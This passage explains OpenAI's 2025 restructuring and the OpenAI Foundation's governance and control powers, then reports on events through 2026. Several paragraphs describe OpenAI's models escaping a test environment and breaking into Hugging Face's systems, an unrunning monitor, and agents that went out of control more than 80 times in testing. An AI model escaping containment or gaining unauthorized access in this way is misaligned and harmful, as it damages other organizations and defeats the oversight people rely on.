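| Who controls the business | The nonprofit's board, which manages it | The PBC's board, with stockholders electing it by default | The PBC's board, which the Foundation appoints |
| What comes first | The mission | Nothing; directors balance | The mission on safety and security; otherwise directors balance |
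| Investors' returns | Capped | Ordinary shares | Ordinary shares, no caps |
| The nonprofit's financial interest | Everything above the caps | Shares, reportedly about $30 billion | 26% of the shares, about $130 billion, and a warrant |

### OpenAI's Class N stock

Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft owned roughly 27% of the company after the deal, a stake worth about $135 billion and slightly larger than the Foundation's. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, through 2032. Altman had told Congress in 2023 that AGI was reserved for the nonprofit to govern, and the restructuring ended that arrangement.

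Only the Foundation holds OpenAI's Class N stock. As long as it keeps this stock, its board alone appoints OpenAI PBC's directors and can also remove them, according to the memorandum published by the California Attorney General (2025). Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation could therefore sell its entire 26% stake and still control the company's board. Bracy belongs to a coalition that fought the restructuring, and she considers this a risk that investors should know about. For anyone who wants the mission to come first, it is one of the structure's better features, because the Foundation can spend its wealth without losing control of the company's board.

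The Foundation also has to approve certain changes in writing. Without its consent, OpenAI PBC cannot:

- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more of OpenAI's Class N stock or, with some exceptions, create other stock that votes on directors
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm.

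This makes the structure much harder to undo than that of an ordinary PBC, where the board and holders of a majority of the voting stock can drop the public benefit.

The Foundation's power to remove directors is less secure than its power to appoint them, because it shares the power of removal. According to Not For Private Gain, which cites the company's charter, holders of two-thirds of the shares can also remove directors, though the other stockholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The campaign fears that investors will use this power against directors who care too much about the mission. That would be very difficult at the moment. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the others would need about nine-tenths of the remaining shares, including Microsoft's. Even if they succeeded, the Foundation would appoint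 the replacement.

The protection weakens if the Foundation sells shares to pay for grants, or if OpenAI PBC issues many new shares. A Foundation with no ordinary shares could still appoint every director, but if enough investors agreed, they could remove a third of the directors every year.

Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board can also decide to give up OpenAI's Class N stock, so this protection depends on how reliable the board's members are.

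### The duty to consider only the mission

The critics' most important gain is a clause in OpenAI PBC's charter about safety and security. On these issues, directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

The board in the earlier example could delay a worrying model for six months at a cost of a billion dollars in sales. An ordinary PBC's directors may weigh that money against the danger to the public and decide either way. OpenAI PBC's directors are not supposed to consider the lost sales at all. If they release the model to meet a revenue target, they have broken their duty even if nothing goes wrong.

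For other decisions, the usual balancing duty in the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024) still applies. No court had ruled on that duty until July 2026, when Delaware's Court of Chancery decided a case about a private PBC that had needed money (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, 2026). A special committee of the company's board had agreed to a financing that would raise two investors' ownership from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, complaining that the committee had not properly checked whether anyone else would offer better terms.

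In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders, but the court held that a PBC's directors must still balance all three sets of interests. It dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had complained mainly about money and had not shown that the committee was uninformed or had a conflict of interest. So if OpenAI PBC's directors accepted a lower price from a more careful buyer, stockholders would probably have trouble suing them. But the ruling would also protect directors who accepted a higher price from a less careful buyer.

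Much therefore depends on which decisions count as safety and security. The agreements include whatever the Safety and Security Committee does in that category, but do not define it generally. Releasing a dangerous model clearly qualifies. Not For Private Gain criticizes the duty for not explicitly covering lobbying, where a company's commercial interest in weak regulation could easily conflict with its mission. The pace of hiring, a computing contract or the date of a stock market listing could also affect safety, but a board could treat each as ordinary business.

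Dismissing a chief executive is another uncertain case. The review of Altman's dismissal in 2023 attributed it to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety. If OpenAI PBC's directors faced the same situation today, they might have to weigh stockholders' losses before acting. The Foundation's board could still put the mission first and replace those directors with people willing to dismiss him, but that takes an extra step. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi, a blogger who follows AI closely, wishes the Foundation had kept the power to hire and fire the chief executive. He thinks an extra layer between the Foundation and the company would matter a lot in a fast-moving situation.

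Directors can also bring profit back into a safety decision by appealing to the mission. A director who wants to release a risky model can argue that OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful rivals for AGI to benefit humanity, that staying ahead takes capital, and that capital depends on revenue. OpenAI used roughly this argument for the restructuring. A director could make it sincerely, and no clause can really prevent that. The duty still requires the director to defend the release as good for humanity, and other directors or a court can then ask for evidence.

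### The power to halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not to the company it oversees. It reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. If the committee could act only after a model crossed a threshold, it would have to rely on tests that the company designs and runs.

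OpenAI PBC also had to sign a contract with the Foundation that gives the committee an effective right of approval over safety and security matters. The committee needed the contract because stockholders do not normally approve a corporation's day-to-day decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that OpenAI has not published the contract's terms. A September 2024 resolution that sets out the committee's authority in more detail was also still private. Outsiders therefore do not know exactly when the committee's most dramatic power applies.

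It is unclear whether the committee can stop work on a model before release. The memorandum mentions development as well as deployment, and its general language seems to allow measures such as pausing a training run, but the only halt it names explicitly is a halt to releases. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests in 2026, so a power to halt only releases could come too late.

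The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on OpenAI PBC's. The agreements place no such restriction on the other members. Zico Kolter, who was chair when the deal closed, can attend all of the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors.

### One group of people on two boards

OpenAI's page on its new structure listed eight Foundation directors, including Altman. All except Kolter also sat on OpenAI PBC's board, so if the Foundation's board considered removing the company's directors, seven of its eight members would be considering whether to remove themselves.

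Within a year of the deal, at least one more Foundation director had to be off the company's board. If the Foundation kept the same eight directors, six could still sit on both boards. The two Foundation-only directors could ask awkward questions and share what they learned, but they could not outvote the other six.

OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit. Directors who sit on both boards know what the company is doing, whereas in 2022 two of the outside directors learned about ChatGPT's launch from social media. Two boards with different members might also fight each other. But the memorandum requires the shared directors to take annual training on their separate duties to each board, which suggests that somebody in the negotiations expected them to struggle to keep those duties apart. The company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers provide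 the training.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's one major attempt to do so, in November 2023, ended with most of the directors behind it losing their seats. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* also found that the directors largely deferred to Altman. The agreements give the Foundation's board stronger formal powers over safety than a PBC's stockholders usually have, but they do not replace the directors who would have to use those powers.

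A majority of OpenAI PBC's directors must be independent, meaning they don't work for the company and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The board itself decides who meets that standard. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI already called some directors independent although they had ties to it through other businesses.

OpenAI PBC must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. This is a clear improvement on ordinary PBC law, which requires a report only every two years and only to stockholders. But the memorandum sets no standards for measuring progress and requires no outside audit, so a vague report might well satisfy it.

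The PBC must also publish the Charter and use its principles in carrying out the mission, so the promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI survived. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter one of the key concessions. *Not For Private Gain* agrees that the Charter matters, but notes that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in OpenAI PBC's certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

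### Who can enforce the terms

The Foundation holds most of the enforcement power. It can dismiss directors, refuse its consent or halt a release. As a stockholder, it can also sue over the balancing duty, since its 26% stake is far above the 2% minimum in the Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023). Other large investors could sue too, but they have little reason to.

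If the Foundation does nothing, the attorneys general can act, though members of the public cannot. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the state's attorney general as the legal representative of a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Bonta's powers come partly from the memorandum, which he signed with the nonprofit and not with OpenAI PBC. Neither side can end it alone, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. If the company's directors ignored safety to make money, a state would therefore most naturally sue the Foundation, for leaving them in place or for failing to stop the release. The state would have to prove that the Foundation's directors had neglected their duty, possibly over a technical judgment on which experts disagreed.

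The attorneys general at least have more information than they would about an ordinary company. Senior people from OpenAI PBC must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's mission committee twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a serious reduction in the rights of OpenAI's Class N stock. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the change at the Foundation's expense. But the notice requirement doesn't give the office a veto. To stop a change, it would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court, and three weeks is not long to prepare a case against one of the best-funded companies in the world.

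### Was the nonprofit fairly paid?

The nonprofit gave up its right to everything above the investors' caps and received 26% of the shares. Whether this leaves the nonprofit better off depends mostly on how much OpenAI will eventually be worth.

Let *V* be the total value that OpenAI produces for all its owners, and *C* the most that investors and employees could have collected under their caps. The old structure would have left the nonprofit with *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* was less than *C*. The new one leaves it with 0.26*V*. The two are equal when

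*V* − *C* = 0.26*V*, so *V* = *C* / 0.74, or about 1.35*C*.

Above that value, the old structure pays the nonprofit more. OpenAI has not published the caps, so *C* has to be assumed. With *C* at $1 trillion, and ignoring the warrant for now, the nonprofit would receive:

- if OpenAI is worth $0.5 trillion: nothing under the old structure, and $130 billion under the new one
- if OpenAI is worth $10 trillion: $9 trillion under the old structure, and $2.6 trillion under the new one.

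At the first value, $0.5 trillion, which is roughly what OpenAI was worth in October 2025, the nonprofit gets $0.13 trillion under the new deal and nothing under its old claim. But the old claim pays much more if OpenAI becomes extremely valuable, so it could be worth more than the new one even if that outcome is unlikely. Suppose that $0.5 trillion and $10 trillion are the only possible outcomes, and that the larger one has probability *p*. On average the old claim pays $9 trillion × *p*, while the new one pays $0.13 trillion × (1 − *p*) + $2.6 trillion × *p*. The old claim is worth more if *p* is above about 2%. Anyone who took OpenAI's own predictions about AGI seriously would have put *p* higher than that.

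The exchange looks worse for the nonprofit if the caps total less. Zvi cites columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the capped claims came to about $272 billion. On that estimate, the nonprofit would have been better off under the old structure if OpenAI was worth more than about $368 billion, which it already was. At a valuation of $500 billion, the nonprofit would have had $228 billion, compared with the $130 billion it got. Zvi thinks the estimate was too low even when Levine made it, and OpenAI had raised more money since, so the true difference was probably smaller.

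Zvi nevertheless calls the exchange a theft of more than $250 billion, and possibly more than $500 billion. He also quotes the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, which suggested that OpenAI might be one of history's worst-performing nonprofits from the public's point of view. The journalist Garrison Lovely used an economist's assumptions about AGI to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion, of which the nonprofit would have received the overwhelming majority. Zvi dismisses that calculation as silly, partly because each extra trillion dollars does less good than the one before, but he agrees with its direction, since most of the money OpenAI might ever make would come in futures where it is worth more than $1 trillion.

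OpenAI's best answer is that the restructuring makes those futures more likely. A right to everything above the caps is worth little if investors won't pay for the computers OpenAI needs to get there. In the two-outcome example, if the old structure gave OpenAI a 10% chance of reaching $10 trillion, the nonprofit's old claim would have been worth $900 billion on average. For the new stake to be worth as much, the restructuring would have to raise that chance to about 31%. Access to capital could make that much difference, but it would be a large effect for a change in the shares.

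Zvi also points out that new investors may well have insisted on uncapped shares, but existing investors had already paid, and OpenAI removed their caps as well. He doubts that existing investors would have demanded refunds, because those who invested when OpenAI was worth less than $200 billion would hardly want their money back now that it was worth $500 billion. Microsoft may be part of the explanation, because its 2019 partnership agreement probably let it block a change of structure, and so demand something for its consent. If so, part of what the nonprofit gave up went toward meeting an earlier commitment to Microsoft.

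The new stake does make money available sooner. Under the old structure the nonprofit might have waited many years for its first payment, possibly until after AGI had changed the world. Taylor stressed that the Foundation now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The Foundation promised an initial $25 billion for curing diseases and for technical work to make society more resilient to AI. Money for resilience is much more useful if it arrives before a disaster.

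The Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to extra shares if OpenAI PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Such a rise would value the company at more than $5 trillion, even without new shares, so the Foundation would receive the extra shares in roughly the futures where the nonprofit lost most from the restructuring. OpenAI has disclosed only that the extra equity would be "significant". To match the old structure's $9 trillion in the example above, the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's share of the company from 26% to 90%, which no investor would plausibly have accepted.

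The officials who approved the deal reviewed more evidence than its critics could see. Jennings made fair treatment of the nonprofit one of her three aims and hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to advise her. OpenAI's nonprofit also had independent financial advisers, and its board approved the terms unanimously. However, Bonta's memorandum relies on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain takes the most careful position, saying that it would be welcome if the shares and warrant together came close to the expected value of the old claim, but that this is unlikely and nobody can check without the terms of the caps and the warrant.

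Whether the price was fair also depends on what the nonprofit kept. Zvi was angry about the money but "reasonably happy" with the terms on control, which he thought would matter more than the profits if they lasted. He worried that they would not, because a board that had given up its financial rights under pressure might later give up its other rights the same way.

The Foundation's stake and warrant give it a financial reason to hesitate before halting a release. If a halt caused OpenAI PBC's shares to fall by 5%, the stake would lose $6.5 billion in value. The warrant also rewards the Foundation for rapid growth. The Foundation's directors are not allowed to consider stockholders' returns when they make decisions about safety. But the Foundation is now one of the largest stockholders, and its returns fund work on curing diseases, so directors could easily persuade themselves that protecting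 the share price is part of the mission.

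## November 2025 to December 2026: the OpenAI Foundation's control in practice

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought the biggest courtroom challenge to its restructuring, but the case left the main questions open. In *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, he argued that OpenAI and Altman had abandoned the founding mission for commercial interests, particularly through the partnership with Microsoft. His claims included unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, meaning the misuse of property donated for a charitable purpose. He sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal as an officer and director, according to Dunya News' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library*.

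In May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). This was a major victory for OpenAI, which might otherwise have lost its chief executive. Because the jury decided the case on timing, it did not rule on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity or whether the nonprofit got a fair price for its claim on profits above the caps. An appeal would have to get past the time limit before it reached either question. The finding also does not affect whether the attorneys general can enforce the restructuring agreements, since their powers do not depend on when Musk sued.

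The trial was more useful as a source of sworn evidence about how the Foundation supervises the company.

### The committee's two formal requests

Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript in its September 2026 assessment of the restructuring agreements, adds that nobody at the company had pushed back.

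This is the best public evidence that the committee uses its powers, but it is hard to weigh because the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Either delay could predate the restructuring, since the committee already existed in 2024. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers accept that the committee has the last word, or that it has only asked for delays they did not much mind. The board of an ordinary company could also have asked for a few more weeks of testing. A delay that management opposed and investors resented would show the value of the special structure, but Kolter did not describe one.

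The first judgment of whether a model is safe enough to release also happens outside the committee. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous abilities, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or a designated substitute decides. The committee can intervene only if it knows that something is wrong.

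### Who knew what before the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, but Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious.

Employees had several chances to stop the tests. One team noticed unusual activity in May but did not understand what it meant. On June 27, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". A failure interrupted the tests in early July, but OpenAI made repairs and resumed them on July 7. OpenAI realized that its own models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and it made its announcement on July 21. It has since acknowledged that one of its main monitoring systems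 was not running on these tests.

Not For Private Gain attributes these decisions to employees, but under OpenAI PBC's charter, the duty to consider only the mission applies to directors. That duty does not guide an engineer in weighing a worrying sign against a testing schedule unless the directors turn it into instructions and check that people follow them.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard about any of this before July. If it had and let the tests continue, its members shared the staff's misjudgment; otherwise, it had no chance to stop the tests. The committee's known interventions all concerned models being prepared for release, while the July incident happened during testing, when no release decision was due.

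The committee's role after the attack is slightly clearer. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a thorough review with outside advisers and "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own brief investigation the same day.

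Several officials wanted more than that:

- Fifteen states had already joined forces in August to demand transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.
- Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He called the decision to keep testing reckless and gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions, as The Next Web reported in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.
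- A member of the House of Representatives told OpenAI that its reply to his own questions was "insufficient" because it had not released the logs he asked for, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office.

OpenAI did change some of its practices. In August it announced new safeguards and said it would slow training while it put them in place. It paused a significant part of the work on its next model, Astra, until the systems involved met a stricter security standard, and restarted its largest training run on August 28. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors work on site in a secure environment, under rules about conflicts of interest, disputes and what they may publish.

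Pausing work on Astra must have been expensive, and nonprofit control is supposed to make such decisions easier. But an ordinary company might well have done the same if its product had just attacked another business and state and federal officials were asking questions. OpenAI presented the pause as its own decision, and the public does not know whether the committee required any of it.

The company's written rules were also out of date. OpenAI had promised to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year but last updated it in April 2025, so it did not describe the new pair of organizations or the committee's power to halt a release. OpenAI had planned to add safeguards for models with "critical" abilities before any model reached that level, but by September 2026 it had put Astra in that category for cyberattacks without updating the framework. Not For Private Gain gives OpenAI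 some credit for recognizing the problem in August, but objects that it was improvising protections it should already have written down.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second, weaker set of rules to comply with SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, and with European rules. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own published framework can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so OpenAI has a reason to promise less in the document that the state can enforce. The second framework mostly covers models that OpenAI offers to outsiders, whereas the older one also covers models it uses internally. Even so, in September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by not publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had disputed a watchdog's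 earlier accusation about a different model.

### The restructuring agreements after a year

Not For Private Gain's September assessment went through the agreements commitment by commitment. Its 20 verdicts divide as follows:

| Verdict | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation still holds OpenAI's Class N stock; the committee has obtained delays |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Regular meetings with the attorneys general; annual training for directors on both boards |
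| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety; giving the Foundation enough staff; a majority of independent directors |
| Uncertain | 1 | Policies on conflicts of interest and committees of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director who serves only the Foundation; the first annual report |

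The most common verdict, "presumed compliant", generally means that there is no public sign of a breach. Outsiders could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the commitments, so the public mostly has to trust OpenAI and the offices of the two attorneys general. OpenAI was not necessarily breaking the other commitments, and the attorneys general may know much more from their private meetings.

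The *OpenAI Report Card* gave a harsher verdict in October. It came from campaigners who had written to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in May. They judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. They also wrote that it had never been realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit. That view may have influenced their grades, but the facts they collected about the boards are useful either way.

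On July 21, 2026, the day it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to the seven directors who sat on both boards. Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank and Vince runs the bank BNY, and both banks are OpenAI customers. On September 9, about six weeks before the deadline for a second Foundation-only director, OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist, would join only the Foundation's board.

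Christiano strengthens the Foundation's board. Stokel-Walker reports that he attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. He and Kolter can therefore both follow what its directors are doing without being responsible for its profits. His background also partly answers Rosie Campbell's complaint at the trial that the directors appointed after 2023 knew too little about safety. The campaigners behind the report card suspect that OpenAI chose him for publicity during the uproar over the attack. Even if so, he still has his expertise and a vote on the Foundation's board.

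The overlap has hardly changed, however. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors (82%) now sit on both boards, compared with seven of eight (88%) before. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, would have to persuade four of those nine to reach the majority of six that the Foundation needs to dismiss anyone from the board they share. Ellen Aprill, a charity-law scholar who has studied OpenAI, thinks the agreements protect the mission better than the original plan would have. But she told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

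Some directors also have their own business interests. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten directors on the board before Christiano joined had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The *OpenAI Report Card* reports that about two months after the restructuring, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares. Altman has more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. He testified that he had recused himself from key discussions with companies he had invested in.

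Recusal is a reasonable answer to a conflict of interest when the board votes on a contract. It is less helpful when a safety decision affects how much OpenAI will buy. A director who owns shares in a company that sells computing power to OpenAI gains when OpenAI trains larger models, so he has a personal reason to oppose a pause in training, but it might not occur to anyone that he should recuse himself from that decision.

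### Oversight without a known staff

The Safety and Security Committee consists of part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them supervise the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. The hires it has announced work on grants and general operations. In September it still had no chief executive.

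OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, seems to see the Foundation's work differently from the attorneys general. He testified at Musk's trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI PBC was the part that "ensures safety". In one sense he is right, since the company has the researchers and the models. But the agreements give the Foundation the job of checking what those researchers and their managers do, and a committee cannot check much if it relies on the company for every test and summary.

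The Foundation has the money to hire the staff it lacks. A hundred investigators at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, a tenth of what the Foundation approved in grants over eight months of 2026. The agreements also require OpenAI PBC to provide, free of charge, the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs. Staff on loan from the company would be better than none, but they would be investigating their own employer.

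Much of the information outsiders would need to judge the committee also remains private, including its contract with the company. Not For Private Gain also asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's February 2026 contract with the Pentagon, what it learned about the failures before July, and how OpenAI would carry out its promise to stop competing with a careful rival.

OpenAI's first annual report on the mission was due around late October 2026, a year after the restructuring closed, but the company had apparently still not published it by early December. The report is the only regular account of the mission that the agreements require the company to give the public, and the year it covers includes the attack on Hugging Face, so the delay matters more than a few weeks' lateness normally would.

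### The word "safely"

Critics found another warning in OpenAI's tax filings. In the filing for 2024, which became public in November 2025, OpenAI gave its mission as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". In the filings for 2022 and 2023, the mission had referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity". Gioino reports that "safely" had been in every earlier filing, but the texts she reprints show that OpenAI used the phrase "safe AI technology" instead before 2022. OpenAI therefore removed every reference to safety from the mission, not just the word "safely".

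Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed the change, took it as a signal that profits now mattered more to OpenAI than safety. He warned that it would be hard to hold either board accountable for safety if neither mission mentioned it. OpenAI said the words had changed "to serve the same goal".

OpenAI has the better legal argument. The new wording matches the purpose in the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, and a summary on a tax form cannot cancel the separate safety clause in OpenAI PBC's charter. Ebrahim's concern still has some merit, because that clause refers directors to the mission. A director who wants to release a model quickly can more easily argue that speed benefits humanity when the mission omits the word "safely".

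The same edit removed the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". This deletion attracted less attention. It made the statement more accurate, because OpenAI had for years needed to show investors a return.

The *OpenAI Report Card* connects the new wording to the closure of four safety teams, the last shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. It describes the closures in one place as following the restructuring and in another as spread over roughly two years, so at least some must have come before the restructuring. The closures are therefore evidence about OpenAI's priorities over a long period, and only partly about the new structure.

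### A charity worth $167 billion

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million. By December 31 it had about $167 billion in assets, making it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times story of December 1, 2026, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The $167 billion figure comes from the first tax filing since the restructuring.

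Other figures for the Foundation's wealth range from $130 billion to more than $220 billion. They differ mainly because they refer to different dates and because some leave out the warrant, the Foundation's right to extra shares:

- $130 billion was the value of its 26% stake when the restructuring closed in October 2025, without the warrant.
- $167 billion is the value at the end of 2025. It consists of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares.
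- $190 billion to $221.5 billion is Not For Private Gain's estimate for the shares alone after OpenAI raised $122 billion in early 2026.

The last estimate is a range because the effect of the new money is uncertain. Investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before they paid in, as OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), and so at $852 billion afterwards. If the Foundation still owned 26%, its shares would be worth $221.5 billion. But if OpenAI issued new shares for the whole $122 billion, everyone else's percentage shrank:

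26% × 730 / 852 = 22.3%, and 22.3% of $852 billion is about $190 billion.

The filing also helps show whether the nonprofit got a fair price. If $140.2 billion was 26% of the company, the whole was worth about $539 billion. Matt Levine estimated that investors' capped claims came to $272 billion. If so, the old structure would have left the nonprofit with $267 billion, or $100 billion more than it had, so the warrant did not make up the difference at that valuation. Zvi thought Levine's estimate was too low, so the true difference may be smaller.

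The Foundation has given away only a tiny part of this wealth. It awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025. In the eight months before December 2026 it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out hundreds of millions, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The approved grants equal about 0.6% of its $167 billion. A private foundation of that size would normally have to distribute about 5% a year, or more than $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so the rule does not apply.

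The Foundation had fair excuses for a slow start, since it had almost no staff and its wealth is in shares of a private company, which are hard to sell. But Taylor had defended the restructuring by saying that it would provide major resources before AGI arrived, and in August 2026 Altman told TIME that he expected to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If Altman was right, most of the Foundation's money will arrive too late for the purpose Taylor described.

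Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the Foundation may pay for things the company would otherwise have to pay for. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a project to help American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic appeared to support the same project from their business budgets. A larger sum may be at stake in OpenAI's reported proposal that AI companies give the US government 5% of their shares. OpenAI has not made clear whether it would issue new shares or hand over existing ones, possibly the Foundation's. Issuing new shares would dilute the stakes of all OpenAI's owners, whereas handing over existing ones could make the charity pay for the company's relations with the government.

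### California goes to court

When California Attorney General Bonta accepted OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, he said he had secured concessions that would ensure "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). On November 16, 2026, he sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI PBC.

In May, a coalition of critics asked him for an independent valuation of the OpenAI nonprofit's assets and a review of its governance before any stock market listing, the Economic Security Project reported. By July, his office had confirmed to the coalition that it was conducting an investigation, Bracy wrote. In September, the office announced that it was investigating the attack on Hugging Face.

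California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He writes that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of obstructing his inquiry by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

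OpenAI rejects how these allegations portray it. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the state was singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognizing when agents depart from their instructions. He said OpenAI would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

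Bonta's complaint relies on California's statutes on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which he could also use against a company that no charity controls. It describes acting safely as a responsibility that AI developers bear "like any business". He does not list a breach of the October 2025 memorandum among his legal grounds. To win on the memorandum or on charity law, he might have to prove that the Foundation's directors had neglected their duties, whereas a nuisance claim concerns the danger to the public.

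The California Attorney General announced the lawsuit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), arguing that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. This is the externality argument that Delaware's Court of Chancery made about Meta, and it leads to the same remedy, law imposed from outside the company. So far, the case supports the view that an ordinary company under strong law would do as well, because OpenAI's special structure did not prevent the incident and the state's first major response used ordinary law.

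The structure still matters to the case in two ways. The memorandum entitles Bonta's office to regular meetings with the leaders of the Foundation and OpenAI PBC, which he would not have with an ordinary company, although his complaint about the subpoenas suggests that those meetings did not give him what he needed. He has also sued the Foundation. If a court makes OpenAI PBC give up profits, the Foundation will bear roughly a quarter of the loss through its shares, and the court could also issue orders against the Foundation directly. That gives the Foundation's directors a financial reason to prevent another incident, which they can weigh against their existing financial reasons to keep the company growing.

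### Whether control would survive a listing

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). In August its finance chief told employees that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner, and OpenAI has since ruled out listing in 2026.

A public listing would not in itself end the Foundation's control, because the public would buy ordinary shares and not OpenAI's Class N stock. Not For Private Gain wants the Foundation to publish any written consent it gives to changes the listing requires. The campaign also wants OpenAI to confirm that the Safety and Security Committee's contract will continue. Outsiders cannot read the contract and do not know whether a listing would alter it.

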